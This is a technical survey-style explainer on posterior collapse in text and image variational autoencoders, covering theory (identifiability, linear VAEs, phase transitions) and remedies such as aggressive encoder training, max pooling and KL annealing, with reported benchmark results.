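The top two models differ by only 0.3 nats in ELBO, but they behave very differently. Given an image of an 8, the model with a rate of 0.0004 produced a 3 as its reconstruction. The one with a rate of 6.2 kept the digit's class and stroke width and varied the rest. The best ELBO of all 209 runs, −80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had a negative ELBO between 90.4 and 91.2 nats, and their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92.

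These near-ties hold only at low rates. At 120 nats and above, the models were about 50 to 80 nats worse than the theoretical line, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to priors that were too weak to match the aggregate posterior. So for the models they could train, the ELBO was clearly worse with very informative codes but almost the same with a code of six nats as with none. With the ordinary weight of 1, most of the architectures with a powerful decoder stored no information in the code.

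These are image results, and the curve for sentences may have a different shape. The pattern also appears in a newer system. In *λ-VAE* (2026), replacing an image VAE's decoder with a PixelCNN led the model to ignore most of the code early in training, while the likelihood stayed comparably good.

### Exact inference does not remove the problem

Chen and colleagues argue that the encoder's error makes collapse the better solution. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, instead assume that inference is exact. They prove that for a given dataset and model parameters, the posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood p(x|z) is the same for every z. Statisticians call such a latent variable non-identifiable because the data cannot distinguish between its values.

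The proof is the same Bayes' rule argument that links model collapse to a decoder that ignores its code. It involves no neural network, encoder or KL term, so collapse can also occur in classical statistical models, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Their example is a model with a hidden label that takes one of two values. Each label has its own Gaussian, and a flexible network maps a draw from that Gaussian to the data. The data are 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. In one maximum-likelihood solution, each label produces one cluster, so the label is informative. In another, both labels produce the whole dataset, which is possible because the network is flexible enough to turn a single Gaussian into two clusters. Both solutions have the same likelihood, but in the second the label is uninformative. If the data had only one cluster, even the solution that matches the true process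 would collapse, because there would be nothing for the label to distinguish. Whether a code is informative therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

In Alemi's terms, the meaningless label has a rate of zero and the informative one has a rate of about 0.69 nats (ln 2), the maximum for a label with two values. Even exact maximum likelihood does not favour the informative label.

Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse comes mainly from the model and the data, not from inference or optimisation. Their theorem supports only part of this conclusion, because it establishes what must be true of the decoder once the posterior has collapsed, but not how training reached those parameters. When several solutions are equally good under the objective, optimisation may determine which one training finds. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an overly restrictive encoder family can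 by itself cause the approximate posterior to collapse while the true posterior remains informative, which is the inference collapse described by He and colleagues.

In practice the KL term of a collapsed VAE is usually near zero and not exactly zero, so a theorem about exact equality covers a case that seldom occurs. Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, define ε-collapse, in which the distance between the encoder's distribution and the prior is at most ε for every data point. Their analysis also assumes exact inference and starts from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule, since p(x) doesn't depend on z:

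∇ log p(z|x) − ∇ log p(z) = ∇ log p(x|z)

The posterior differs from the prior to the degree that the likelihood changes as the code z moves. This holds for any decoder that is smooth in z, including an LSTM. Kinoshita and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on the distance between the posterior and the prior. The bound grows with the square of the minimum rate at which the decoder network's output changes with z. It requires a simpler decoder, in which the network turns z into the parameters of a standard distribution over the whole input.

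### Where the argument weakens

With a perfect autoregressive decoder, ignoring the code improves the objective by exactly the encoder's error, so the advantage shrinks as the encoder improves. If the error were zero, the objective would have the same value whether the model used the code or ignored it.

A text VAE with a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior has zero encoder error only when it has fully collapsed. Suppose the model generates sentences up to some maximum length from a fixed vocabulary, so that there are finitely many. The average of their true posteriors, weighted by each sentence's probability, always equals the prior. Zero encoder error requires every true posterior to be Gaussian, and a finite average of Gaussians equals the Gaussian prior only when all of them equal the prior. This is true even for weak decoders, but for them the benefit of using the code outweighs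 the encoder error, as in the top row of the two-sentence table.

Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach (2021), in *VAE Approximation Error*, reach a related result for VAEs whose encoders and decoders both belong to exponential families, which include the Gaussian and other common distributions. The encoder can match the true posterior exactly only if the decoder's parameters are a linear function of fixed features of the code. Deeper networks don't enlarge the set of models that meet this condition. The ELBO pulls its optimum away from the maximum-likelihood solution and towards that set. One example is a text model for document search that generates a document's word counts from a binary code. In its published form, the encoder could match the true posterior only under full collapse. Changing the form of the encoder allowed solutions in which the code is informative.

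So making the encoder network larger won't remove the penalty, but a richer family of distributions might reduce it. The theorem doesn't cover normalizing flows, for example, though Bowman and colleagues gained little from them. The error can also approach zero without the model approaching the set when the encoder and decoder are both nearly deterministic, but Shekhovtsov and colleagues doubt that this is a natural solution for a VAE.

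The argument also assumes that a model ignoring the code needs no nats to transmit it. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) keeps the bits-back reasoning but changes the set-up so that this assumption fails. The code z must carry an auxiliary message about the image, which takes the same number of nats whether or not the autoregressive decoder then uses z. The best decoder needs H(x|z) nats for the image if it uses the code and H(x) if it doesn't. Since H(x|z) is never larger than H(x), using the code is optimal however strong the decoder is.

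The weakest premise is that the decoder is universal, meaning that it can fit any distribution. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) note that a model could do this by storing the probability of every possible string in a lookup tree, but the tree grows exponentially with string length. They prove that there are distributions that models cannot fit if their size and running time grow only polynomially, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory that is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

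One example is strings that consist of a logical formula followed by a solution, meaning an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it. Checking such a string is easy. But after writing the formula, an autoregressive model must give the next symbol a probability above zero only if some solution starts with that symbol, and working this out can be as hard as solving the formula.

Latent variables can avoid the problem if they come before the text, as the code does in a VAE, but they don't help if they come after it. A model can first draw a hidden solution and then write a formula that it satisfies, so every step is easy. Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models with latent variables of this kind can generate sets of strings that no ordinary autoregressive model of polynomial size can match.

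The proof refutes the premise as a general claim but gives little evidence about ordinary sentences. Its hidden variables are discrete strings whose length can grow with the text, which makes them very different from 32 Gaussian numbers. Nobody has shown that an LSTM's errors on Yahoo questions are related to hard logical problems.

The empirical evidence that finite decoders benefit from a code is mixed. The VAE that used its code on Yahoo fit the text better than the plain LSTM. Kingma and Welling observed in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that the models with the best test likelihoods combined latent variables with autoregression, among other techniques. However, *Re-examination of the Role of Latent Variables in Sequence Modeling* (2019) concludes that continuous latent variables gave sequence models no practical benefit, despite their supposed theoretical advantage. Earlier,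 such variables had brought large gains on raw audio, but these gains did not carry over to text.

Chen and colleagues call information preference an asymptotic view, which holds only when training optimises the lower bound well, and they still used KL annealing and free bits in their experiments. In the Yahoo runs, the VAE that collapsed under ordinary training had a negative ELBO on held-out text 0.7 nats worse than the VAE that used its code. Ordinary training had therefore failed to optimise the bound well, so the cause of the collapse in that case must lie in how training proceeds.

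## Why training gets stuck at the collapsed solution

A text VAE usually begins training very close to collapse. The encoder computes the mean μ and log variance log σ² with a linear layer, and He and colleagues drew the initial weights of their text models from the range −0.01 to 0.01. Weights that small give μ ≈ 0 and σ ≈ 1 for every sentence, so the encoder's distribution nearly matches the prior. The decoder's weights on the code are just as small, so its predictions hardly depend on the code. Training has to move both networks out of this state together.

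### The first steps of training

For one dimension of the code, with z = μ + σε, these derivatives of the ELBO drive the encoder's updates:

∂ELBO/∂μ = E[∂ log p(x|z)/∂z] − μ

∂ELBO/∂σ = E[ε · ∂ log p(x|z)/∂z] + 1/σ − σ

The expectation in each line is the error signal from the decoder, and the other terms come from the KL divergence. If the decoder's predictions don't change with z, the error signal is zero, and the KL term pulls μ to 0 and σ to 1. If the encoder returns the prior for every sentence, z is noise, and the decoder predicts best by ignoring it. Once the decoder ignores z and the encoder returns the prior, neither network can raise the ELBO by changing on its own.

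Near this state the code carries almost no information, whereas the earlier words reach the decoder without any noise and are useful immediately.

Bowman and colleagues argue that the model ignores z at first because of this head start and because an LSTM decoder is sensitive to small changes in its hidden state, including those caused by sampling the code. Once the error signal to the encoder has faded, the KL term removes whatever the encoder had started to store.

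Bowman and colleagues (2016) called the collapsed solution an "undesirable stable equilibrium". Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, used almost the same phrase for an image VAE with 24 layers of latent variables, trained on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Requiring the code to carry a minimum amount of information made the model use its latent layers more fully.

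A KL term that falls to zero fits this account, but it doesn't reveal whether the encoder or the decoder fails first.

### An encoder that lags behind the decoder

He et al. studied why training gets stuck by writing the ELBO as log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)). An encoder update can change only the divergence. A decoder update can raise log p(x), but it can also shrink the divergence by moving the true posterior towards the encoder's current output. If the encoder is still returning the prior, the decoder can do this by ignoring the code.

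This pressure can be large. Suppose the decoder has begun to use a one-dimensional code, so that the true posterior for some sentence has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while the encoder still returns a standard Gaussian. The KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior is then 2.8 nats. On Yahoo, He et al.'s best VAE beat the plain LSTM by only 1.3 nats in total.

To observe this, they built an artificial dataset of 20,000 sequences, each ten tokens long, with a vocabulary of 1,000. An LSTM generated each sequence from a hidden two-dimensional point drawn from one of four clusters, and its weights were large enough that the point strongly affected the tokens. They then trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code and LSTMs half the size of the generating one.

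"Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders" plots 500 held-out sequences at four stages of training, with the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the encoder's mean on the vertical axis. The code has only one dimension, so the true posterior is easy to compute numerically by evaluating it at closely spaced values of z between −20 and 20. The two means agree for points on the diagonal. For points on the horizontal axis away from the origin, the decoder responds to the code but the encoder's mean is still zero. If all the points are at the origin, the model has collapsed.

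Under ordinary training, all 500 points started at the origin, spread out along the horizontal axis, and returned to the origin by the end. So in this experiment the decoder did begin to depend on the code, a step that the simplest account of early training omits, but the encoder did not adapt to match. A decoder cannot improve the ELBO by depending on a code that is pure noise, so the spread most likely grew from differences between the encoder's means that were too small to see on the plot.

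In another experiment, the weights started at positive values between 0.04 and 0.06, so the encoder's means began well away from zero but were almost the same for every sequence. Ordinary training quickly moved the means back to zero. The encoder can therefore move fast when the KL term drives it, even though it moves slowly when it depends on the weak error signal from the decoder.

### Updating the encoder more often

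The remedy that He and colleagues proposed, often called aggressive training, leaves the model and the objective unchanged and alters only the order of the updates:

1. Draw a random batch of sentences and update only the encoder. Repeat with new batches until the ELBO has stopped improving over ten updates, which usually takes 30 to 100 updates.
2. Draw another batch and update only the decoder, once.
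3. After each pass through the data, estimate the mutual information between sentences and codes on the validation set. When it stops rising, switch to ordinary training for the rest of the run.

The switch usually came within five passes. On the artificial data, this procedure moved the points onto the diagonal and kept them there.

In single runs on Yelp, the KL term rose with the number of encoder updates per decoder update, from only 1.1 nats with a fixed budget of 10 to 3.6 with 30 and 4.2 with 50. He and colleagues had noticed that the decoder's gradients were much larger than the encoder's, so they also tried encoder learning rates up to 50 times the decoder's. This was no substitute for extra updates, because the model still collapsed at 2, 4 and 6 times the decoder's rate, and the KL term exploded at 8 times and above. Pretraining is another way to train the encoder ahead of the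 decoder.

He and colleagues compared the method with a plain LSTM, an ordinary VAE and the semi-amortised VAE (SA-VAE), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018. In an SA-VAE, the encoder makes a first guess at μ and σ for each sentence, and gradient steps on that sentence alone improve the guess before the decoder uses it. He and colleagues used ten steps. All the VAEs had 1,024-unit LSTMs.

| Model | Yahoo NLL | Yahoo KL | Yelp NLL | Yelp KL |
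|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| VAE, ordinary training | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| SA-VAE | 329.2 | 0.1 | 357.8 | 0.3 |
| VAE, aggressive training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
| SA-VAE with KL annealing | 327.2 | 5.2 | 355.9 | 2.8 |
| VAE, aggressive training and KL annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |

*Averages over five random seeds, in nats. The NLL is exact for the LSTM and an importance-sampling estimate for the others.*

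Aggressive training was the only method in the comparison that prevented collapse on both corpora without annealing. Its effect on likelihood was less consistent. Without annealing, the VAE scored 328.2 on Yahoo and the plain LSTM scored 328.0 (lower is better), so the latent code did not improve likelihood. On Yelp the VAE scored 356.9 against the LSTM's 358.1, a lead of 1.2 nats, while the LSTM's results had a standard deviation of 0.6 across seeds. When aggressive training was combined with annealing, the VAE beat the LSTM on both corpora. The same annealing schedule on its own still ended in collapse.

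These gains are small. A Yahoo text averages about 79 words, so a gain of 1.3 nats lowers perplexity by less than 2%.

The ELBO results only partly support the claim that training misses a better solution. On held-out Yahoo text, the VAE with aggressive training alone had a negative ELBO of 329.8, worse than the collapsed VAE's 329.1, although it had a better estimated likelihood. The collapsed model was therefore ahead on the ELBO, which training maximises, as the coding argument about encoder error would predict. Aggressive training beat the collapsed model's ELBO only when combined with annealing. On Yelp, the model that used its code was ahead on both measures, with a negative ELBO of 357.9 against 358.5.

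When both used annealing, the SA-VAE matched aggressive training on Yelp and fell 0.5 nats short of it on Yahoo. Without annealing, it collapsed on both corpora, even though its refinement steps are designed to make the encoder's distribution more accurate. A likely reason is that ten gradient steps starting near the prior change that distribution little while the decoder barely responds to the code.

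The SA-VAE was also much slower to train. It took 53.0 hours on Yahoo and 59.4 on Yelp, compared with 11.8 and 21.4 for aggressive training and 5.4 and 5.8 for ordinary VAE training.

Collapse was milder on images. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the ordinary VAE with a PixelCNN decoder kept a KL term of 1.5 nats and beat the plain PixelCNN. Aggressive training raised the KL term to 2.5 nats and improved the NLL from 89.41 to 89.05.

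### Encoders that make sentences look alike

The encoder's design may also contribute to collapse. Text VAEs usually compute μ and σ from the LSTM's last hidden state, which mostly reflects the end of the text because recurrent networks tend to lose information about early words. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (Long, Cao and Cheung, 2019) argues that different texts therefore get similar feature vectors, so their distributions over codes overlap. A sampled code then carries little information about which text it came from, so the decoder gains little from it, and the KL term pushes all the distributions to the prior.

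The first test used a model small enough to plot, with three hidden units in the encoder and a three-dimensional code, trained on Yahoo. In the standard model, the feature vectors crowded into a small region and the KL term soon fell almost to zero. With a penalty on the cosine similarity between the feature vectors in each batch, the vectors spread out and the KL term settled above zero.

The penalty was hard to optimise in larger models, so max pooling in the encoder replaced it. For each hidden unit, the encoder takes the largest value over all positions in the text, and computes μ and σ from these maxima. Max pooling adds no parameters, and in the small model it spread the features more than the penalty had.

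In full-size models trained with KL annealing, the standard encoder gave an NLL of 328.6 on Yahoo and 358.1 on Yelp, with KL terms of 0.0 and 0.3. Max pooling gave 327.2 and 356.0, with KL terms of 3.7 and 3.1. Aggressive training had a lower NLL than max pooling, by 0.5 nats on Yahoo and 0.1 on Yelp, but it needed more than 600,000 parameter updates on each corpus, compared with fewer than 200,000 for max pooling. Averaging the hidden states helped least, especially on Yelp, where the texts are longer. Long and colleagues expected this, because averages over many positions tend to be similar.

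Annealing mattered for max pooling too. Without it, max pooling scored 328.6 on Yahoo, worse than the plain LSTM's 328.0, and 357.6 on Yelp, better than the LSTM's 358.1. Aggressive training alone had also done worse than the LSTM on Yahoo and better on Yelp.

Long and colleagues describe the lack of dispersion in the encoder's features as a partial cause of collapse. The similarity measurements alone can't establish that, since an encoder that receives no useful error signal will produce similar features anyway. They also found low similarity under aggressive training and suggested that this training works by spreading the features out, but any encoder that has learned to tell texts apart will have spread-out features, however it learned to do so.

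The pooling result is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the encoder alone. But pooling also gives the error signal a direct path to every position in the text, whereas in the standard encoder the signal must travel back from the last state through the whole sequence. This may let the encoder learn faster, so the result also fits the lag account.

### Collapse with a linear decoder

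Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, found the same failure in a linear VAE, which has neither a powerful decoder nor an inaccurate encoder. The encoder is linear, and the decoder draws the data x, a vector of real numbers, from a Gaussian with mean Wz + m and the same variance s² in every direction, called the observation noise. This model is probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method whose likelihood has an exact formula.

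Each column of the matrix W ties one code dimension to one direction in the data. If a column is zero, that dimension has no effect on x and has collapsed. Let λ be the variance of the data along one of its principal directions. Lucas and colleagues, building on an older analysis of the classical model, show that a small push of a zero column towards this direction changes the log-likelihood by an amount with the same sign as

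λ/s² − 1

If the data's variance along the direction, λ, is larger than the noise variance, s², the column grows until its squared length is λ − s², and the dimension's average KL term is then ½ ln(λ/s²). If the noise variance is larger, the column shrinks back to zero and the dimension stays collapsed.

Suppose the data has variances of 4, 0.8 and 0.2 along its three principal directions, the code has two dimensions, and the noise variance is fixed at s² = 1. The first code dimension captures the first direction, with a squared weight of 3 and a KL term of ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats. The second could capture the direction with variance 0.8, but the noise variance is already larger than that. Leaving out a constant, the average loss along this direction is 0.400 nats with a weight of zero and 0.432 with a squared weight of 0.25. The second dimension's weight therefore stays at zero, and no change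 to the encoder can help, because a nonzero weight makes the likelihood itself worse.

If training can also adjust the noise, the second dimension can grow. With one dimension in use, the best noise variance is the average of the remaining variances, (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which is below the second dimension's variance of 0.8. As that dimension grows, the noise variance falls to 0.2, and the two KL terms end at 1.50 and 0.69 nats. Lucas and colleagues describe the collapsed solution as a local maximum when the noise is fixed too high and a saddle point when the noise is learned.

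They also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood, so in this model the KL term doesn't create the local maxima where training can get stuck. When the columns of W are orthogonal, the encoder can match the true posterior exactly, and the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. When they aren't, a small rotation of the code brings them closer to orthogonal. The rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged but makes the posterior easier to match. This raises the ELBO, so the starting point can't have been a local maximum.

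A linear VAE can collapse even when its trained encoder matches the true posterior exactly, so collapse doesn't require a lagging encoder. Lag may still explain the collapse in the experiment on artificial sequences, where the plots showed the encoder falling behind.

Higher noise also led to more collapse in nonlinear networks. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 code dimensions on images of handwritten digits, and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. With the noise fixed at 10, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1.

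Learning the noise did not solve the problem as fully as the linear theory suggests. Runs that started at a noise of 10 ended at 1.32 with 74% of the dimensions collapsed, while runs that started at 1 ended at 1.18 with 48% collapsed and a better ELBO. Results on photographs of faces also depended on the starting value. Nonlinear VAEs can therefore have collapsed local optima that the linear analysis doesn't predict.

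Training linear VAEs with sampled codes, as in normal practice, made the ELBO rise more slowly and reach a lower final value than training with the ELBO's exact formula. This supports part of the early-training explanation, because it shows that sampling noise alone makes the code harder to learn.

### Two recent theories of when collapse starts

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the noise condition to nonlinear networks with Gaussian decoders. The paper starts from the fully collapsed solution, where the decoder always outputs the average data point and the encoder always returns the prior, and calculates whether any small change to the two networks raises the ELBO. None does when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. The condition is the same as for the linear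 VAE because the linear part of the change determines whether the ELBO rises. The paper calls the onset of collapse a phase transition, the physics term for a sharp change of behaviour at a threshold, as when water freezes.

In three tests, the KL term reached zero close to the predicted threshold. The first used 256,000 artificial data points with eight coordinates and a largest variance of 1, and the code collapsed once the noise variance reached 1. The second used CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels, with a predicted threshold of 23.78. The third used convolutional networks on small pictures of clothing, with a predicted threshold of 22.15. It raised the weight on the KL term instead of the noise variance. With a Gaussian decoder, a KL weight of β moves the threshold exactly as multiplying the noise variance by β would.

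In the curve fitted to the artificial data, the KL term falls to zero without a jump, and its slope is almost zero at the transition threshold. Only its curvature changes abruptly. The proof assumes that the rescaled data are Gaussian and covers only small changes around the collapsed solution. Below the threshold, training can escape full collapse but may still leave many latent dimensions unused, as it did in the experiments of Lucas and colleagues. Li and colleagues leave other kinds of decoder to future work.

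*λ-VAE* (2026) traces collapse to the derivative with respect to σ given at the start of this section. The KL part of that derivative, 1/σ − σ, is about 2(1 − σ) near σ = 1. If the decoder's error signal shrinks faster than the KL part as σ approaches 1, the KL part dominates and the latent dimension settles at the prior. *λ-VAE* calls this gradient imbalance and proposes that autoregressive decoders are especially prone to it.

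The second cause it proposes is that sampling destroys information. If the aggregate posterior matches the prior, a dimension carries about −ln σ nats, which is 0.69 nats at σ = 0.5 but only 0.11 at σ = 0.9. As σ rises, the decoder receives less information and sends back a weaker error signal, which allows σ to rise further.

The evidence comes from artificial clusters of points and four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the error signal to the KL part separated collapsed dimensions from active ones with 99.8% accuracy. But the dividing line was at a ratio of about 0.006, when it should be 1 under the idealised argument, so the theory doesn't explain where the line falls, although the ratio identifies collapse well. The claim about autoregressive decoders is supported by one experiment with a PixelCNN, in which 378 of 512 code dimensions collapsed.

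The proposed remedy keeps the KL term for a standard deviation of σ but samples the code with the smaller standard deviation σ^λ, where λ is at least 1. This raised the number of active units from 14 to 29 out of 30 on images of handwritten digits. However, the KL term is now smaller than the true KL divergence of the distribution being sampled. With μ = 0, σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the KL term is 0.32 nats, while the true divergence is 0.92. The objective is therefore no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(x). On Omniglot, the setting with the best reconstructions also produced worse samples from the prior.

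### What plays the part of noise in text

Neither the linear analysis nor these two theories has been tested on text. A text decoder outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so it has no noise variance to set too high. The nearest equivalent is the uncertainty in its predictions, which it learns during training, much like the learned noise in a linear VAE. The rule that a code is useful when the data varies more than the decoder allows for still has a counterpart for text.

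Suppose the code has one dimension and adds z·a to the decoder's score for each word before the scores become probabilities, where a is a small number that differs from word to word. At each position, let r be the value of a for the word that actually occurs, minus the average value the decoder expected there. Let v be the variance of a under the decoder's prediction. Add these up over the sentence to get R and V. For small a, the best encoder sets μ to about R and leaves σ near 1. The average change in the ELBO from using the code is then approximately

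½ (average of R² − average of V)

R² measures how much real sentences vary in the direction the code controls, and V measures how much variation the decoder predicts. For a Gaussian decoder, the same calculation recovers the condition λ/s² > 1.

Suppose a corpus consists of two equally likely sentences, "a a" and "b b", and the code adds cz to the score of "a" and subtracts cz from the score of "b". A decoder that predicts the two words independently is off by c in the same direction on both, so R² is 4c². The variance V expected under its predictions is only 2c², so the ELBO rises by c². An autoregressive decoder is off by c on the first word and then predicts the second with certainty, so R² and V are both c² and the ELBO does not rise.

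This holds for any autoregressive decoder that predicts the correct distribution for each word given the earlier ones, because its errors at different positions are then uncorrelated and R² equals V on average. At the collapsed solution, such a decoder is exactly at the threshold, where a small dependence on the code neither helps nor hurts. The coding argument leads to the same tie between solutions.

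The calculation assumes the encoder has already learned to output μ = R. If the encoder still returns μ = 0 for every sentence, the R² term disappears and the ELBO falls by ½V with either decoder. With the independent decoder and the two-sentence corpus, using the code lowers the ELBO by c² before the encoder has learned and raises it by c² afterward.

The lag account and the early-training account may therefore describe two parts of one process. Early in training, an LSTM has not yet learned how the words of a sentence depend on one another, so its errors are correlated and the code could help. This benefit shrinks towards zero as the LSTM learns to use the earlier words. An encoder that improves too slowly misses the period when the code could have helped.

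This would fit the finding that extra encoder updates are needed only in the first few passes through the data. But the calculation applies only to very weak codes, so it can't predict how good a solution with several nats in the code will be.

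## Annealing the KL weight

An encoder that learns too slowly misses the period in which the code could have helped. KL annealing tries to lengthen that period by making the code cheap at first. It multiplies the KL term by a weight β:

weighted objective(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

When the KL weight β is 1, the objective is the ELBO. When β is 0, there is no KL penalty, and the model is an autoencoder with sampling noise that the encoder can shrink. For any β below 1, the objective can exceed log p(x), so it is no longer a lower bound.

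The KL term is the sum of the mutual information and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. The earlier lower bound on the average loss therefore becomes:

average weighted loss ≥ H(data) − (1 − β) · I(x; z) + β · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

When the KL weight β is 1, the mutual information between the text and the code cancels out of the loss, so a strong decoder gains nothing from using the code. When β is 0.5, each nat of information in the code can lower the loss by half a nat.

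Very weak codes follow the same pattern. With a KL weight of β, letting such a code shift the decoder's word scores gives a gain of ½(average of R²/β − average of V), where R² and V are again the real and the predicted variation in the direction the code controls. For a perfect autoregressive decoder, R² and V have equal averages, so the gain is positive for any β below 1 and zero at β = 1. A low weight therefore pushes the model away from collapse once the encoder has begun to respond to its input, but this push disappears when the weight reaches 1.

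### Warm-up from 0 to 1

Bowman and colleagues started with β at 0, raised it to 1 along a sigmoid curve, and tuned the speed of the rise. A sigmoid stays near 0 for a while, climbs quickly and levels off. One example, equivalent to a curve in *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models*, is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 4500)/500))

where t is the training step. The weight is 0.05 at step 3,000, 0.5 at step 4,500 and 0.95 at step 6,000.

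The simpler alternative is a linear schedule, β = t/N until β reaches 1. Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016) used it in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* to train image VAEs with up to five layers of latent variables, and called it warm-up. They had noticed that code units which collapsed early in training stayed inactive to the end. With warm-up, more units were active early on, and training later pruned some of them. On Omniglot, warm-up improved the test log-likelihood by 1.1 nats with one layer and by 3.0 nats with five. The decoders in these models were not autoregressive, so a code that survived the warm-up could still improve reconstruction by more than its KL penalty at β = 1.

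Bowman and colleagues plotted the unweighted KL term over the first 50,000 steps on the Penn Treebank and described a pattern they saw often. The KL term spikes while its weight is small, drops sharply as the penalty takes effect, and then rises slowly until training converges. They interpreted the spike as the model storing information in the code with little penalty, and the slow rise as the model learning to pack more information into it.

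However, the KL term can spike even when the code carries no information about the text. At β = 0, sampling noise only makes reconstruction harder, and the encoder can reduce it without penalty. If the encoder shrinks σ to 0.01 and leaves μ at 0 for every sentence, the KL term is 4.1 nats per dimension, even though the code has the same distribution for every sentence. This may explain why the KL term rose early in He and colleagues' Yelp run while the mutual information stayed small.

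### Returning to the full objective

After the warm-up, the model trains on the ordinary ELBO. Annealing doesn't change the optima of this objective, only the parameters from which this last stage starts. If there is an informative optimum nearby, the model can keep using the latent code. Otherwise the KL term gradually removes the information, and annealing only delays the collapse.

In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) exactly analysed a linear VAE trained by gradient descent on high-dimensional data made of a hidden signal plus noise. When the KL weight β is above a threshold, the code collapses however long training continues. As β rises, the model also spends longer on a plateau before it starts to recover the signal. Well-tuned annealing speeds up convergence, but they don't show that it improves the final result.

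In He and colleagues' main experiments on Yahoo and Yelp, β rose linearly from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs. Averaged over five seeds, the KL term, the mutual information and the number of active units all ended at 0.0 on both corpora, so the latent code carried no information. The NLL was still 0.4 nats better than with ordinary VAE training on each corpus, at 328.6 on Yahoo and 357.9 on Yelp.

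Starting with a good encoder doesn't prevent collapse. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (2019), Li, He and colleagues first trained the encoder as part of an autoencoder on the Penn Treebank, then trained the VAE on the full ELBO with a fresh decoder. The model collapsed immediately. With an annealed weight, it kept a KL term of 1.0 nats and two active units, and they suspected that raising β back to 1 had brought the model most of the way back to collapse.

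He and colleagues also tried warm-ups of several lengths, from 0 to 1, and found that the code stayed in use only when β rose slowly enough:

| Length of warm-up (steps) | Yahoo NLL | Yahoo KL | Yelp NLL | Yelp KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 328.4 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.2 |
| 50,000 | 328.3 | 0.7 | 357.7 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 327.5 | 4.3 | 356.8 | 1.9 |
| 120,000 | 327.5 | 7.8 | 356.9 | 2.7 |

With the two longest warm-ups, the VAE beat the plain LSTM's 328.0 nats on Yahoo and 358.1 on Yelp. Aggressive encoder training with the original short warm-up was still 0.9 nats better than the best of these VAE results on each corpus. He et al. concluded that the schedule needs careful tuning because the right one depends on the data and the architecture.

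The failure of annealing in their main table therefore applies to only one schedule. A long warm-up probably works because the encoder has caught up with the true posterior by the time β reaches 1, so encoder lag then does little to push the decoder towards ignoring the code. The remaining tendency to collapse comes from encoder error, and the ELBO often differs by a nat or less between using and ignoring the code.

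### Holding the weight below 1

Another option is to keep β below 1 throughout training. The model then adds information to the code as long as another nat of KL reduces reconstruction loss by more than β nats. Long and colleagues write that a constant weight below 1 generally avoids collapse but worsens NLL. In He and colleagues' runs, this held only for low weights.

| Weight β | Yahoo NLL | Yahoo KL | Yahoo MI | Yelp NLL | Yelp KL | Yelp MI |
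|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 360.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 358.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 328.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 357.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 328.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 358.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM language model | 328.0 | – | – | 358.1 | – | – |

*Averages over five seeds, in nats. MI is the estimated mutual information.*

At β = 0.2 the model clearly uses the code, but its log-likelihood is 4.2 nats worse than the plain LSTM's on Yahoo and 2.6 nats worse on Yelp. On Yahoo, its reconstruction loss is 316.8 nats, 12.3 below that of the collapsed VAE, but its KL is 19.1 nats. With a weight of 0.2, the KL adds only 3.8 nats to the training loss, so using the code lowers that loss. The unweighted bound on the likelihood counts all 19.1 nats, which is more than the reconstruction saving.

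Much of the KL term measures mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. With an estimated mutual information of 3.3 nats, this mismatch would account for the other 15.8. The weighted objective hardly discourages it, since at β = 0.2 a nat of mismatch lowers the objective by 0.2 and a nat of information raises it by up to 0.8. The decoder trains on codes from the region where the encoder places them, but the model's likelihood averages over codes from the prior. If that region holds only a tiny share of the prior's probability, good reconstructions from it add little to p(x). Sentences generated from the prior also start from codes on which the decoder had little training.

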